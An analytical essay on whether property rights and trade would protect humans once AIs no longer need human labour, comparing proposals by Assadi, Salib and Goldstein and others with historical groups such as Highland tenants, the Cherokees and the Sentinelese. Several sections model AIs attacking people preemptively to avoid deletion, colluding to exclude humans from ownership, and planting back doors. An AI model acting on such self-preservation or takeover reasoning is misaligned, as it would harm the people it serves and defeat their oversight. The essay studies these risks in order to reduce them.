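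### Could AIs agree on a rule that excludes people?

Assadi considers three other rules that AIs might settle on. The first is that a single superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, owns everything. Property rights would not protect people in that case, because there would be no other owners to be alarmed if people's property were taken. Assadi puts the chance of AI software improving itself explosively, without extra chips, at 5 to 10%. Otherwise, he expects a long period in which AIs, because their abilities are so uneven, work alongside people and come to rely on human property law. He wrote this when the best models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. Models have improved a great deal since, so the period may be shorter than he expected.

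The second rule would give property only to those who are very good at coordinating with one another. Human law already treats animals this way. A farmer can own a pig and kill it without worrying that this makes the farm less secure. Assadi replies that people leave animals out because they cannot make deals with them, but AIs and people can talk to each other. He borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, who suggested that ants could do useful work cleaning the insides of pipes if anyone could explain the job to them.

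He adds that a man selling ice cream on the beach may not understand how Amazon works, yet Amazon does not take his ice cream. But the police and courts that protect the seller do not answer to Amazon. If AIs also ran the police and courts, people would have nobody else to appeal to.

Filan objected that animals clearly try to avoid being killed, and people kill them anyway. Assadi answered that animals kill one another too, and that most people have never considered that something more powerful might one day follow their example. But people who work on AI risk have considered it, and Filan's impression is that most of them still eat meat. This is weak evidence that fear of setting a precedent does not restrain people much.

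The third rule is that only AIs can own property. Assadi doubts that AIs would coordinate well enough to impose it. Some researchers expect AIs to build trust by showing one another their code, but neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AI that runs on them. AIs could jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one of the builders might hide a back door in that AI.

Excluding people would not take perfect coordination, though, because the line between humans and machines is easy to see. Matthew Barnett expects that line to blur. He thinks companies will keep using AIs at many levels of ability because smarter models cost more to run, and some people may enhance their own intelligence. AIs could then divide the world into workers and owners as easily as into humans and machines. One critic replied that once technology had stopped improving, AIs could predict every later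 change in the balance of power and work out whether they would ever suffer for robbing people. The AIs' fear of being robbed next would then protect people only while the future remained uncertain.

Assadi also argues that giving AIs no rights would give them a reason to unite against people. The line between slave and free mattered in Haiti, for example, where Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French colonists in 1804, after enslaved people had won their freedom.

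Among historical cases, Assadi worries most about Tasmania, where British colonists killed many of the island's people in the 1820s and 1830s. The government sent most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many soon died. Assadi thinks this happened because the two sides shared no legal system and the colonists had no Tasmanian government to negotiate with. But a colonial agent, George Augustus Robinson, did negotiate with the survivors, and they gave themselves up in return for promises that the government did not keep.

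The Cherokees had treaties with the United States and had adopted its farming methods and a similar form of government, but it still drove them from their land in the 1830s. Assadi argues that the removal was irrational because it made other tribes less willing to trust American offers. If he is right, the case shows that a powerful government may break its promises even when keeping them would serve it better.

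### Making trade pay better than conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to own property and make contracts, but their argument relies on people having something to sell. Under present law, a company can delete an AI whose goals don't suit it. A capable AI that expected this would have a reason to attack first, and people who expected an attack would have a reason to shut it down sooner. Salib and Goldstein give the outcomes these values:

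| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever people do, and the same is true for people. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if both had held back.

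A peace treaty would not solve the problem, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. A legal right not to be switched off would solve it only if the total payoff were large enough. People would have to leave the AI more than 1,000 to make obedience better than revolt, and keep more than 3,000 for themselves to make the arrangement worthwhile. The total must therefore exceed 4,000, so 5,000 would be enough but 3,999 would not.

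Salib and Goldstein's solution is many small trades. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. If each side gains 3 from every trade, after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

This works only if later trades are worth nearly as much to both sides as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein leave any decline in value out of their model and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were necessary. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, which is less than the gain from attacking. Trading is better than attacking only if the decline is below 0.06% per trade. With one trade a day, an AI would have to value next year's trades at about 80% or more of this year's. A patient AI could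 easily meet that condition if it expected to keep trading.

A known end date would be more dangerous. If both sides knew that people would have nothing left to sell in four years, people would expect the AI to attack then and might attack sooner, and the AI could foresee that. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result requires trade with no fixed end. Even without a fixed end, if either side expects the other to attack, its best response is to attack as well. Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs legal rights would help by showing that people intended to trade.

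They also acknowledge that the arrangement fails once human labour has no value to AIs. People could still sell land and other resources, but only until the AIs had bought them all. The arrangement could fail earlier if energy, which people also need, were the scarce resource. Assadi's argument is meant for the period after human labour has lost its value.

Under both proposals, it is unclear why a company would pay to create an AI that keeps its own wages. Assadi suggests that companies could train AIs to hand over their earnings voluntarily, or that the law could give the company a stake in what its AI earns. Filan replies that anyone who could reliably train an AI to give away its wages could also train it not to rob people. Assadi expects the first AIs to be easy to train in this way, but later generations to drift from what their makers wanted, which is when property rights would matter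 most.

Giving AIs property could also make them more dangerous, since they could use it to buy weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would make AIs' rights conditional on not increasing their ability to harm people, and would not let them copy or improve themselves freely. Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or something similar at roughly 5 to 10% if governments follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

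### War, compromise and sunlight

Barnett argues that even a much stronger party usually loses less by compromising than by going to war. He thinks this, rather than generosity, is why billionaires pay workers wages and why countries with hardly any army survive beside powerful neighbours.

Salib and Goldstein give a numerical example of why compromise can be better for both sides. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40%. Any peaceful division that gives both sides more than 40% is better than fighting. The same calculation gives very different results if the AI is almost certain to win:

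| Resources a war destroys | AI's chance of winning | What people could get in a peaceful deal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 40–60% |
| 20% | 99% | 1–21% |
| 1% | 99% | 1–2% |

A compromise could therefore prevent a war and still leave people with almost none of their property. In the last two rows, how much they could keep depends mainly on how much damage they could do. Salib and Goldstein mention an automatic system that would destroy resources valuable to AIs if the AIs took over. It might deter an attack, but a false alarm could be catastrophic.

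One of Barnett's critics cited an estimate that only 8% of recorded history has been free of war. Barnett replied that most dealings between people were peaceful even in the other 92%. That is true, but a group that loses its property in one war may never get it back.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against a related hope, that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has so much more to use. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, he imagines AIs surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. To let sunlight reach Earth, they would have to give up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18, the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune, which Arnault would not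 hand over just because he can afford it.

You could instead try to sell Arnault something, which Yudkowsky compares to asking $77 for a cookie. Even if Arnault would enjoy the cookie that much, he can buy one elsewhere for far less. An AI that can make everything people make would likewise have an alternative to buying from them.

Sparing Earth might mean giving up more sunlight than this, because Earth moves. If the collectors could not turn aside as Earth passed, they would have to leave a ring open all the way around the Sun. The ring would take up about 0.004% of the sphere, equivalent to about $7 million of Arnault's fortune. That is still a tiny fraction, but Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not give up the sunlight just because the amount is small.

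Yudkowsky treats sunlight as something AIs would have to give to people, like the $77 that Arnault doesn't give to strangers. Assadi's argument is about what AIs would refrain from taking, and Arnault doesn't take $77 from strangers either. That restraint would protect the sunlight only if AIs recognised people's right to it. Property law today barely addresses light that a machine in space intercepts on its way to Earth, so people would need to establish that right before anyone built the collectors.

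### Losing ground without theft

People could also lose most of their economic weight while every court upheld their property. Suppose wealth returns 10% a year, and people spend 3% of theirs each year while AIs that own property reinvest everything. Human wealth then grows by 7% a year and AI wealth by 10%. If growth compounds continuously, the ratio of human wealth to AI wealth after *t* years, as a fraction of its starting level, is

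*e*^(−0.03*t*)

which is about 5% after a century. How far people's share of all wealth falls depends on where it starts:

| People's share at the start | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 31% |
| 50% | 18% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 0.55% |

Over the same century, people would become about 1,100 times richer.

Their share would fall faster if AIs were also better investors. If AIs earned 12%, the ratio would fall to 0.7% of its starting level rather than 5%. Established owners often lose share when new industries grow, as landed aristocrats did to factory owners in the nineteenth century. An index fund lets people own a little of every large listed company, but not of a start-up that AIs founded and financed with their own savings. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property, because they would earn more than people and invest their earnings.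 Barnett doesn't claim that people will own everything forever either.

A shrinking share does little harm to people buying furniture, but it matters when they have to bid against AIs for land or energy. Take a person with $1 million who spends $30,000 a year, including $10,000 on rent and energy. After a century, they can spend $33 million a year. If rent and energy prices rose by 5% a year, the same home and energy would cost about $1.5 million a year, which they could easily afford. If those prices rose by 10% a year, in line with AI wealth, the same home and energy would cost $220 million a year, and the person could not afford to stay in their home, even though they could buy nearly any manufactured object.

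A tax based on the market value of land might force out even someone who owned their home and its energy supply. If AIs controlled the government, they could legally use such a tax to clear people off land the AIs wanted for data centres.

Returns of 10% also could not continue indefinitely, since energy use growing at that rate would exceed the sunlight reaching Earth within a century. Once returns fell below 3%, people who kept spending 3% of their wealth each year would use up their savings. At a return of 1%, their wealth would halve every 35 years.

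### Who owns the wealth?

These calculations treat people as a single owner, but most people own very little. According to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, the poorer half of the world's adults had 2% of all wealth, and the richest tenth had 76%. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, the average American household had about $1.06 million, but the median household had $193,000. Spending 3% of its wealth a year would give the median household about $5,800, compared with about $32,000 if all households had equal shares. Much of the median household's wealth is likely to be its home, which saves it rent but provides no cash.

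*The Intelligence Curse* argues that AI could make these differences permanent. Rich investors now have to find and recruit talented people, so someone with talent but no money can become rich. Once AI could do the same work, investors could run as many copies of the best researcher or founder as they could afford. People who already had capital would stay richer than everyone else, even if AIs that saved more eventually became richer than any human.

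Drago and Laine doubt that governments would redistribute much of this wealth. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes every large fall in inequality to war, revolution, state collapse or plague. That is good reason to doubt that governments would break up existing fortunes in normal times. Taking a share of new wealth as it appears may be easier, as some oil funds have shown, because nobody has to give up what they already own.

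Governments could give each person shares in AI companies or hold the shares in a public fund. It would be harder for a government to threaten to take away personal shares, but people might sell them in a bad year and have none left later. A fund could prevent those sales, but people would depend on whoever ran it.

If an American fund took a fifth of every household's wealth and paid out 3% a year in equal amounts, the middle household's income from wealth would rise from $5,800 to about $11,000. That is too little to live on, but it would double every ten years if the fund grew by 7% a year.

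The fund's share of all wealth would still shrink if other owners reinvested everything. To keep the fund's share at 20%, the government could charge the other owners 0.6% of their wealth each year and put the money into the fund. The charge has to equal the fund's share multiplied by the fraction it pays out each year, here 20% of 3%. The fund and everyone else's wealth would then both grow by 9.4% a year, and the payments would double about every seven years. The government could instead require every new company to give the fund a fifth of its shares, which would bring in the start-ups that an index fund misses. Either way, the government would need enough power over the largest owners, human or AI, to make them comply.

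An American fund would not help people in other countries, and Drago and Laine expect governments to have difficulty extending payments to foreigners. A country without AI companies could buy shares in foreign ones while it still had wages to tax. Its citizens would then depend on foreign courts to enforce their claim.

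## Historical groups whose labour was not wanted

People who trust property rights to protect humans from AI and people who doubt it both appeal to history. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presented AI as an extinction threat, and readers on the forum LessWrong then argued about whether an economy of AIs would rob people. Roko Mijic began the exchange by arguing that many AI firms would compete and that all would want governments to stop theft. A sceptic answered that AIs would have no reason to respect the property of people whose labour was useless to them. The defenders of property pointed out that pensioners, disabled people and rich people living on capital gains keep what they own without working.

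The sceptics listed groups that the law had barred from owning property, such as slaves and, for centuries, married women. They also cited the English enclosures, in which landowners divided up fields and pastures that villagers had shared. Slavery is a poor guide to a world with AGI, because slaveholders wanted people's labour above everything else. Groups whose work the powerful had stopped wanting, or had never wanted, make a better comparison. Pensioners, British aristocrats, the Amish, the Sentinelese, tenants in the Scottish Highlands and Native Americans all fit that description at least partly, and some fared much better than others.

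### Pensioners

In early 2026, the average retired American worker received about $2,070 a month from Social Security, the public pension. Rich countries spend around 8% of their output on public pensions. Many older people also have savings. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, the median household headed by someone aged 65 to 74 had about $410,000, more than twice the median for all households.

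A public pension, unlike savings, is not the recipient's property. In 1956 the United States deported Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. The government also stopped his pension, although he had paid Social Security taxes for 19 years. The Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension in 1960 by five votes to four. It ruled that paying into the system gives nobody a property right to the benefits, so Congress can change them.

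Congress has rarely dared to cut Social Security benefits, because pensioners vote. About 75% of American citizens aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with about 48% of those aged 18 to 24. When Social Security was running out of money in 1983, Congress raised the full retirement age from 65 to 67, but the full increase applied only to people born in 1960 or later, who were then 23 or younger. Greek pensioners had less protection after 2010, when their government depended on foreign lenders who did not need their votes. The government cut pensions repeatedly to meet the lenders' terms.

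Younger voters also support pensions because they expect to grow old. Suppose each worker pays $6,000 a year to fund pensions of $20,000 a year. A 40-year-old who expects to work for another 25 years and then live for 20 will pay in $150,000 and hopes to collect $400,000. Ignoring interest, she gains if the system has more than a 37.5% chance of still existing when she retires. For a 25-year-old with 40 years of payments ahead of her, the chance has to be above 60%. An AI that paid the same tax and never retired would lose money however secure the system was. Guive Assadi argues that it might support pensions anyway if it expected to become obsolete and live on its savings.

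Relatives are another protection, and one LessWrong reader pointed to Nazi Germany as a test of this. Between January 1940 and August 1941, doctors and officials gassed about 70,000 patients from hospitals and asylums, whom Nazi propaganda described as a burden on everyone else. Families grew suspicious of the death notices, and some complained. On 3 August 1941 the Catholic bishop of Münster, Clemens von Galen, condemned the killings in a sermon. He warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, it could also kill invalids, old people and disabled soldiers. Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing three weeks later.

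But the killing continued less visibly, through starvation and drug overdoses, and the total probably reached 250,000 or more by the end of the war. Galen's warning, like Assadi's argument, relied on people's fear of being next. It frightened a wartime dictatorship into changing its methods but did not save most of the victims.

### British aristocrats after 1870

In the 1870s, fewer than 7,000 people owned about four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom, and landowners dominated both houses of Parliament. Cheap imported grain then pushed down farm incomes, and farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value by the early twentieth century. The House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911, and most hereditary peers lost their seats in 1999. Governments raised the top rate of inheritance tax from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1920 and 80% by 1950.

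The families lost much less wealth than power. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), by the sociologists Matthew Bond and Julien Morton, traces the fortunes of hereditary peers through probate records, which list what people owned when they died. According to an article on this research in The Conversation, the peers' mean wealth in today's money fell from over £20 million in the early twentieth century to about £5 million after the Second World War, then recovered to nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis.

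A few enormous fortunes raise these averages, but the median peer with a probate record was a millionaire in every decade. The records leave out wealth held in trusts, so many families were richer than they appear. Nearly a quarter of the peers who died in this period have no record, and some of them may have had too little to need one.

Peers' wealth began to fall among those who inherited their titles from about 1922, soon after the government doubled the top rate of inheritance tax, rather than when farmland began to lose value. Other rich people were losing ground too. The richest 1% owned about 70% of Britain's wealth at the end of the nineteenth century and less than 20% in the early 1980s. Peers lost wealth because they were rich, and being aristocrats seems to have made little difference.

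The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that people who hope to live on their capital in an AI economy would be in the position of the aristocrats, who lost control even though they began the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and the government. Most of the growth went to newcomers who built factories and railways. Suppose an economy doubles in size, and newcomers capture half of the new wealth while existing owners share the rest. A group that began with everything would then own three-quarters. After five such doublings it would own 24%, although its members would be 7.6 times richer. If newcomers captured only 1% of the new wealth each time, the group would still own 97.5% after five doublings, but Millidge thinks existing owners today probably capture less than half of new wealth.

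Matthew Barnett borrows the comparison and finds it reassuring. Most of the wealth industrialists made did not come at the landowners' expense, so many aristocrats prospered as their class declined. He thinks people could likewise lose most of their influence to AIs and still live better than before. He sees no moral reason to prevent that if the AIs' minds are sophisticated enough to deserve freedom. Millidge also expects people to live well for a long time, but he wants to stop AIs from becoming independent because people could never regain control once that happened.

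The peers' record supports Barnett's claim that a group can lose power and remain rich. It is weaker evidence that such a group is safe, because industrialists wanted secure property for themselves and many wanted to join the aristocracy. In 1895 the ninth Duke of Marlborough married Consuelo Vanderbilt, an American railway heiress, and received $2.5 million in railway shares. When British governments wanted the aristocrats' land for other people, they paid for it. Under an act of 1903, the state lent Irish tenants the money to buy their farms and gave the landlords a 12% bonus on the price. Russian landowners got nothing when the Bolsheviks confiscated their estates in 1917.

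One reader of Barnett's argument raised another difference. Newcomers overtook the aristocrats by earning money, but competition could keep AIs' wages close to the cost of running them, which would leave them nothing to save. In that case the humans who owned the AIs would keep the wealth, and the aristocrats' history would be a poor guide to what happens to everyone else, since most people own too little to live off their wealth as aristocrats did.

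### The Amish and the Sentinelese

About 400,000 Amish live in North America, nearly all in the United States. They are Christians who mostly travel by horse and buggy, and their children leave school at about 14. In 1961 federal tax agents seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who refused for religious reasons to pay Social Security tax. Newspapers sympathised with him, and in 1965 Congress exempted self-employed Amish from the tax in return for giving up the benefits. In 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, although Wisconsin law required them to stay.

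These exemptions place little burden on other Americans, because the Amish make up only about 0.1% of the population. They may burden Amish children more. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have asked the children whether they wanted to stay in school.

The Amish are useful to their neighbours because they sell food and furniture, build houses, and pay income and property taxes. The law protects their way of life but does not give them land. Their population doubles about every 20 years, and they have to buy farms at market prices, so many now work in carpentry or small factories instead of farming.

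The Sentinelese come much closer to being a group that nobody needs. Perhaps 50 to 150 people live by hunting, fishing and gathering on North Sentinel Island, which India governs. They trade with nobody and attack most people who land. India ended its occasional gift-giving visits in the 1990s and forbids anyone to approach the island. In 2018 the islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had paid fishermen to take him there. Police arrested the fishermen and left Chau's body on the island.

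North Sentinel covers about 60 square kilometres, or one part in 55,000 of India's territory. To leave it alone, India runs some patrols and gives up whatever it could earn from fishing or tourism. India spares the island partly because many Indians, including the anthropologists who advised the government, think contact would kill the Sentinelese, who have probably never been exposed to the diseases that outsiders carry. As Yudkowsky argued about sunlight, having little to lose by sparing people is not enough by itself to make someone spare them.

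Their neighbours, the Great Andamanese, had a good harbour that the British wanted. Britain opened a prison colony there, at Port Blair, in 1858. Disease and, to a lesser extent, violence reduced the Great Andamanese from several thousand people to 19 by 1961. Today India plans a port, an airport and a new town on Great Nicobar, an island further south where a few hundred Shompen live in the forest. The project would use part of their reserve. The government says the project will not disturb them, but critics fear that disease and the loss of forest could wipe them out. So India protects North Sentinel but is prepared to take greater risks with people who live on a valuable shipping route.

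### Kelp and sheep in the Scottish Highlands

Highland landlords first tried to stop their tenants from leaving and later paid them to go. In the late eighteenth century, landlords on the western coast and islands made large profits from kelp, a seaweed ash used to make soap and glass. War with France cut off cheaper foreign supplies, and by about 1810 kelp sold for around £20 a ton. The tenants who cut, dried and burned the seaweed received perhaps £2 or £3 of that.

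Landlords therefore feared losing workers to Canada and supported the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803, which required ships to give emigrants more space and food. Its supporters presented it as a humane law, but it also more than doubled the fare. Landlords also divided farms into crofts too small to live on, so that families had to make kelp to pay the rent. Demand for their labour made these workers less free, as it had in eastern Europe after the Black Death.

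After the war, imports and new chemical processes drove the price of kelp below £4 a ton by the late 1820s. A hypothetical example shows why this was so dangerous for the tenants. Suppose 100 families on an island each pay £5 a year in rent and make two tons of kelp a year, on which the landlord makes a profit of £15 a ton. He earns £3,500 a year from them, so he will refuse a sheep farmer's offer of £1,500 a year for the same land. Once the profit on kelp has gone, he earns only £500 from the families and gains £1,000 a year by replacing them with sheep, even though they work as hard as before.

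Landlords elsewhere in the Highlands had already made that choice. Between about 1807 and 1821, managers of the Sutherland estate moved thousands of people out of the inland valleys to make room for sheep, and sent many of them to the coast to fish. Parliament repealed the restrictions on passenger ships in 1827, and some landlords began paying emigrants' fares. Blight destroyed the potato crop in 1846, and between 1848 and 1851 John Gordon of Cluny shipped nearly 3,000 people from South Uist, Barra and Benbecula to Canada.

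The landlords did nearly all of this legally. Many Highlanders believed that families who had lived on clan land for generations had a right to stay, but the courts recognised only the landlord's title and the tenant's lease, if there was one. Property law therefore helped the landlords remove the tenants. People in an AI economy could have the same problem if they depended on a home, a pension or a public service that the law did not treat as theirs.

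Personal ties made some difference. Norman MacLeod of Dunvegan, a clan chief on Skye, spent so much on feeding his tenants during the famine that he had to leave his castle and take a clerk's job in London. But other chiefs who fell into debt evicted their own clansmen or sold their estates to outsiders. Gordon, for example, bought South Uist from the chief of Clanranald in 1838.

Tenants gained real protection only in the 1880s. Crofters on Skye refused to pay rent and fought the police who came to evict them, and the government sent in marines. The Reform Act of 1884 gave many crofters the vote, and the following year they elected several of their own candidates to Parliament. An act of 1886 gave crofters secure tenure and let a commission reduce their rents. By then, competition from Australian wool had made sheep farming less profitable, so landlords also had less to gain from evictions.

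### Harvests and inequality after the English enclosures

Before enclosure, farmers in many English villages owned scattered strips in large open fields, and villagers could graze animals or gather fuel on common land. From about 1750, the owners of three-quarters of a parish's land, measured by value, could ask Parliament to divide all of it into separate private farms. In a parish where one lord owned 60% and two farmers owned 8% each, those three could overrule 60 smallholders who shared the remaining 24%. Fewer than 10% of people could vote in elections for Parliament, which decided these requests.

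*The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) finds that enclosure increased both harvests and inequality. Parishes that expected to gain most were the most likely to apply, so a simple comparison of enclosed and unenclosed parishes would mislead. The paper instead uses the success of petitions from nearby parishes, which probably went before similar committees of MPs. A parish whose neighbours' petitions usually passed was more likely to enclose, for reasons that had little to do with its own soil.

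On this estimate, enclosure raised wheat yields by 45%. It also raised the Gini coefficient for land, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.22, when the average was already 0.74. The 45% applies to parishes where Parliament's decision determined whether land was enclosed. For the average parish the gain was roughly 10%, because many had already enclosed some land by agreement. Rents on enclosed plots rose by about 25%, so landlords received a good part of the benefit.

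Many people lost land or the use of the common through legal enclosure. Enclosure was expensive, and smallholders who could not borrow their share of the cost might have to sell. Research described by the Cato Institute found that the number of small landowners in Northamptonshire fell by 21% in parishes that were enclosed and did not change in parishes that stayed open. Villagers who had used the common by custom often could not prove a right to it and received nothing. The economic historian Jane Humphries estimated that a cow kept on the common could bring in the equivalent of nearly half a farm labourer's wage.

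On LessWrong, one reader cited the enclosures as an example of an elite enriching itself by impoverishing everyone else. Another replied that English living standards rose for all classes in the century that followed. Both are partly right. Real wages grew very slowly until about 1840, so many of those who lost their land died before living standards improved much.

Those who left could at least look for other work. Heldring and colleagues find that people were more likely to move away from enclosed parishes, and that these migrants were more likely to go to industrial areas, which they seem to have chosen mainly because they were close by. The migrants were no more likely than others to work in manufacturing. But employers in industrial areas wanted workers, whereas people who lost their land in an economy with AGI would have nowhere to go where their labour was scarce.

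### Native Americans

In the early eighteenth century, colonists in South Carolina needed their Native neighbours. The colony exported an average of about 54,000 deerskins a year, which Native hunters supplied in exchange for cloth, guns and tools. Britain, France and Spain also competed for Native allies. By the 1820s, hunters had killed most of the deer, the United States no longer feared that European rivals would arm the tribes of the south-east, and cotton planters wanted the tribes' land.

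*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) treats relations between Native Americans and white settlers as a choice between buying land and fighting for it. As The American Conservative explains the model, violence is more likely when fighting costs less, and bargaining is easier when land rights are clear and widely recognised. The International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the article reports that treaties were frequent and battles few from the founding of the United States until about 1830. After that, warfare gradually became the normal way to settle disputes.

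Treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade between 1790 and 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. The standing army that the United States built up for its war with Mexico in the 1840s helps to explain the change. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* recounts the argument that, before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias.

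But a treaty does not prove that both sides agreed freely. If taking a piece of land by force would cost settlers $60,000, they would pay up to $60,000 to avoid the fight. If other taxpayers fund an army that covers all but $10,000 of that cost, the settlers will offer at most $10,000. A tribe that values the land at $40,000 must then either sell for far less than that or fight a war it expects to lose. If it sells, the deal still counts as a treaty. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested this idea on treaties with the US government and concluded that the government had used military strength to lower the prices it paid.

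The removals of Native people in the 1830s took place in the period when treaties outnumbered battles. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in May 1830, by 102 to 97 in the House. The historian Claudio Saunt estimates that the government moved about 80,000 Native people west of the Mississippi during the decade.

The Cherokees resisted through the courts. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority on Cherokee land, but neither Georgia nor President Andrew Jackson acted on the ruling, and Georgia gave the land to its citizens by lottery. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed a treaty selling the whole territory for $5 million. The Cherokee government rejected it, and more than 15,000 Cherokees signed a petition against it, but the US Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. Soldiers rounded up most of the remaining Cherokees in 1838. Roughly 16,000 people went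 west, and perhaps 4,000 of them died.

The Seminoles of Florida instead fought a war against removal from 1835 to 1842. It killed about 1,500 American soldiers, mostly through disease, and cost the United States at least $30 million, six times what it had agreed to pay for the Cherokees' land. The army deported about 4,000 Seminoles, but a few hundred stayed in swamps that few settlers wanted, and their resistance made removal so expensive that the government eventually stopped trying.

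The Acadians, French settlers around the Bay of Fundy in what is now eastern Canada, lived peacefully beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century. They farmed salt marshes they had drained with dykes, so they took little of the land on which the Mi'kmaq hunted. They also had no large army, paid for by others, to fight for them. Either of these facts could explain the peace. It ended in 1755, when British forces began deporting the Acadians. British colonists then took over their farms.

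### Comparing the cases

| Group | Did the stronger side want its land or money? | Could it vote or resist? | Did the strong have ties to it? | Did a third party enforce its rights? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American pensioners | Partly, to reduce taxes | Yes, by voting | Yes, as relatives and future pensioners | Courts, within limits set by Congress | Kept savings and pensions |
| British aristocrats after 1870 | Yes, through taxes and land reform | Yes, through votes and seats in Parliament | Yes, through marriage and business | Courts | Lost power but stayed rich |
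| Amish | Very little | They could vote, though few did | Yes, as neighbours and customers | Congress and the Supreme Court | Kept their way of life |
| Sentinelese | No | No vote, and only bows and spears | No | Indian police and coastguard | Live undisturbed |
| Highland tenants before 1886 | Yes, for sheep | Hardly any votes, and scattered riots | Sometimes, through the clan | No, courts enforced evictions | Lost their land |
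| South-eastern tribes in the 1830s | Yes, for cotton | No vote, and war mainly in Florida | Some, through trade and marriage | The Supreme Court tried and failed | Lost their land |

The groups that fared worst lived on land that someone stronger wanted, and they had neither votes nor a court that could enforce its rulings. Ties to the powerful did not protect them. Many Cherokees had white relatives, and some Highlanders shared a surname with the landlord who evicted them. The Sentinelese have fared better without such ties, and nobody with power over them has much use for their island.

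Other people also wanted the pensioners' and aristocrats' money, but both groups kept much of it. They could vote, and the courts treated them like other owners. English villagers who lost their commons were in much the same position as the Highland tenants. The crofters' fortunes improved within a few years of their getting the vote. This is the best evidence that political power mattered in its own right, though the falling price of wool makes that evidence less clear.

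Six groups are too few to establish a rule, since they cover only about four of the 16 possible combinations of four yes-or-no conditions. Groups with votes also tended to have favourable courts and relatives in powerful positions, so it is impossible to tell which of these protected them. None of the six groups had valuable land and a strong outside protector but lacked the vote. People might be in that position if they had to rely on a well-designed AI to enforce their rights. Oman's citizens, who share in the oil money without much of a vote, suggest that other combinations can work.

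The choice of cases also affects the result. The people arguing on LessWrong picked examples that suited them, and surviving groups such as the Amish are easier to think of than groups that vanished without leaving written records. The record would look worse with more groups who lost valuable land, and horses would also belong in the bottom half of the table. A list of disabled people, prisoners and refugees in rich democracies today would look better, since most of them receive food and shelter although few employers want their work.

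### Which conditions could protect people from AI systems or their owners?

Human owners of AI would have some of the ties that have protected pensioners, but they would not expect to need a public pension, so they would not share the 40-year-old's reason for supporting one. They might want a safety net in case they lost their fortunes to a rival, though a billionaire could buy one privately.

AI systems would have no human relatives and would not grow old. Developers could try to give them some concern for humans in place of family feeling. The history of the Highland chiefs is a reason to want that concern to be strong. Chiefs who were mildly attached to their tenants acted on that attachment while it cost them little, but often stopped once their estates were in debt. An AI firm losing business to more ruthless competitors would be under similar pressure.

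The Great Andamanese were nearly wiped out after the British settled on their land to use its harbour, while the Sentinelese, a short boat trip away, were mostly left alone. In an AI-run economy, people would likewise be safest where machines had no use for what they owned. That might be true of most farmland and housing, but only in the early years. A law that reserved land and energy for people would therefore be hardest to uphold long after it passed, when breaking it had become much more profitable.

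There would also be far more people to accommodate. India gives up very little by leaving an island to 150 people, but eight billion people use most of the world's good farmland. Reserving enough of it for them would be a large sacrifice for an economy confined to Earth and a tiny one for an economy that had spread across the solar system. The dangerous period could therefore come after the economy stops needing human labour but before it spreads that far.

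People in democracies have an advantage that the Cherokees and the Highland tenants lacked, because they already have nearly all the votes and the owners of AI companies have very few. Aristocrats kept their wealth partly because the law already treated it as theirs when their power began to fade. People who own little now could use their votes to acquire shares or a legal right to energy while governments still depend on them.

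Enforcement is harder to secure in advance. The Cherokees won their case in the Supreme Court but still lost their homeland, because the court relied on a president who did not want to carry out its ruling. Automated police and soldiers could ignore a court in the same way. Rival powers could help for a while, as Britain and Spain helped the south-eastern tribes by competing for them as allies. That competition ended when the rivals no longer needed Native soldiers, and countries or AI companies would have the same reason to stop competing for people who could add nothing to their side.
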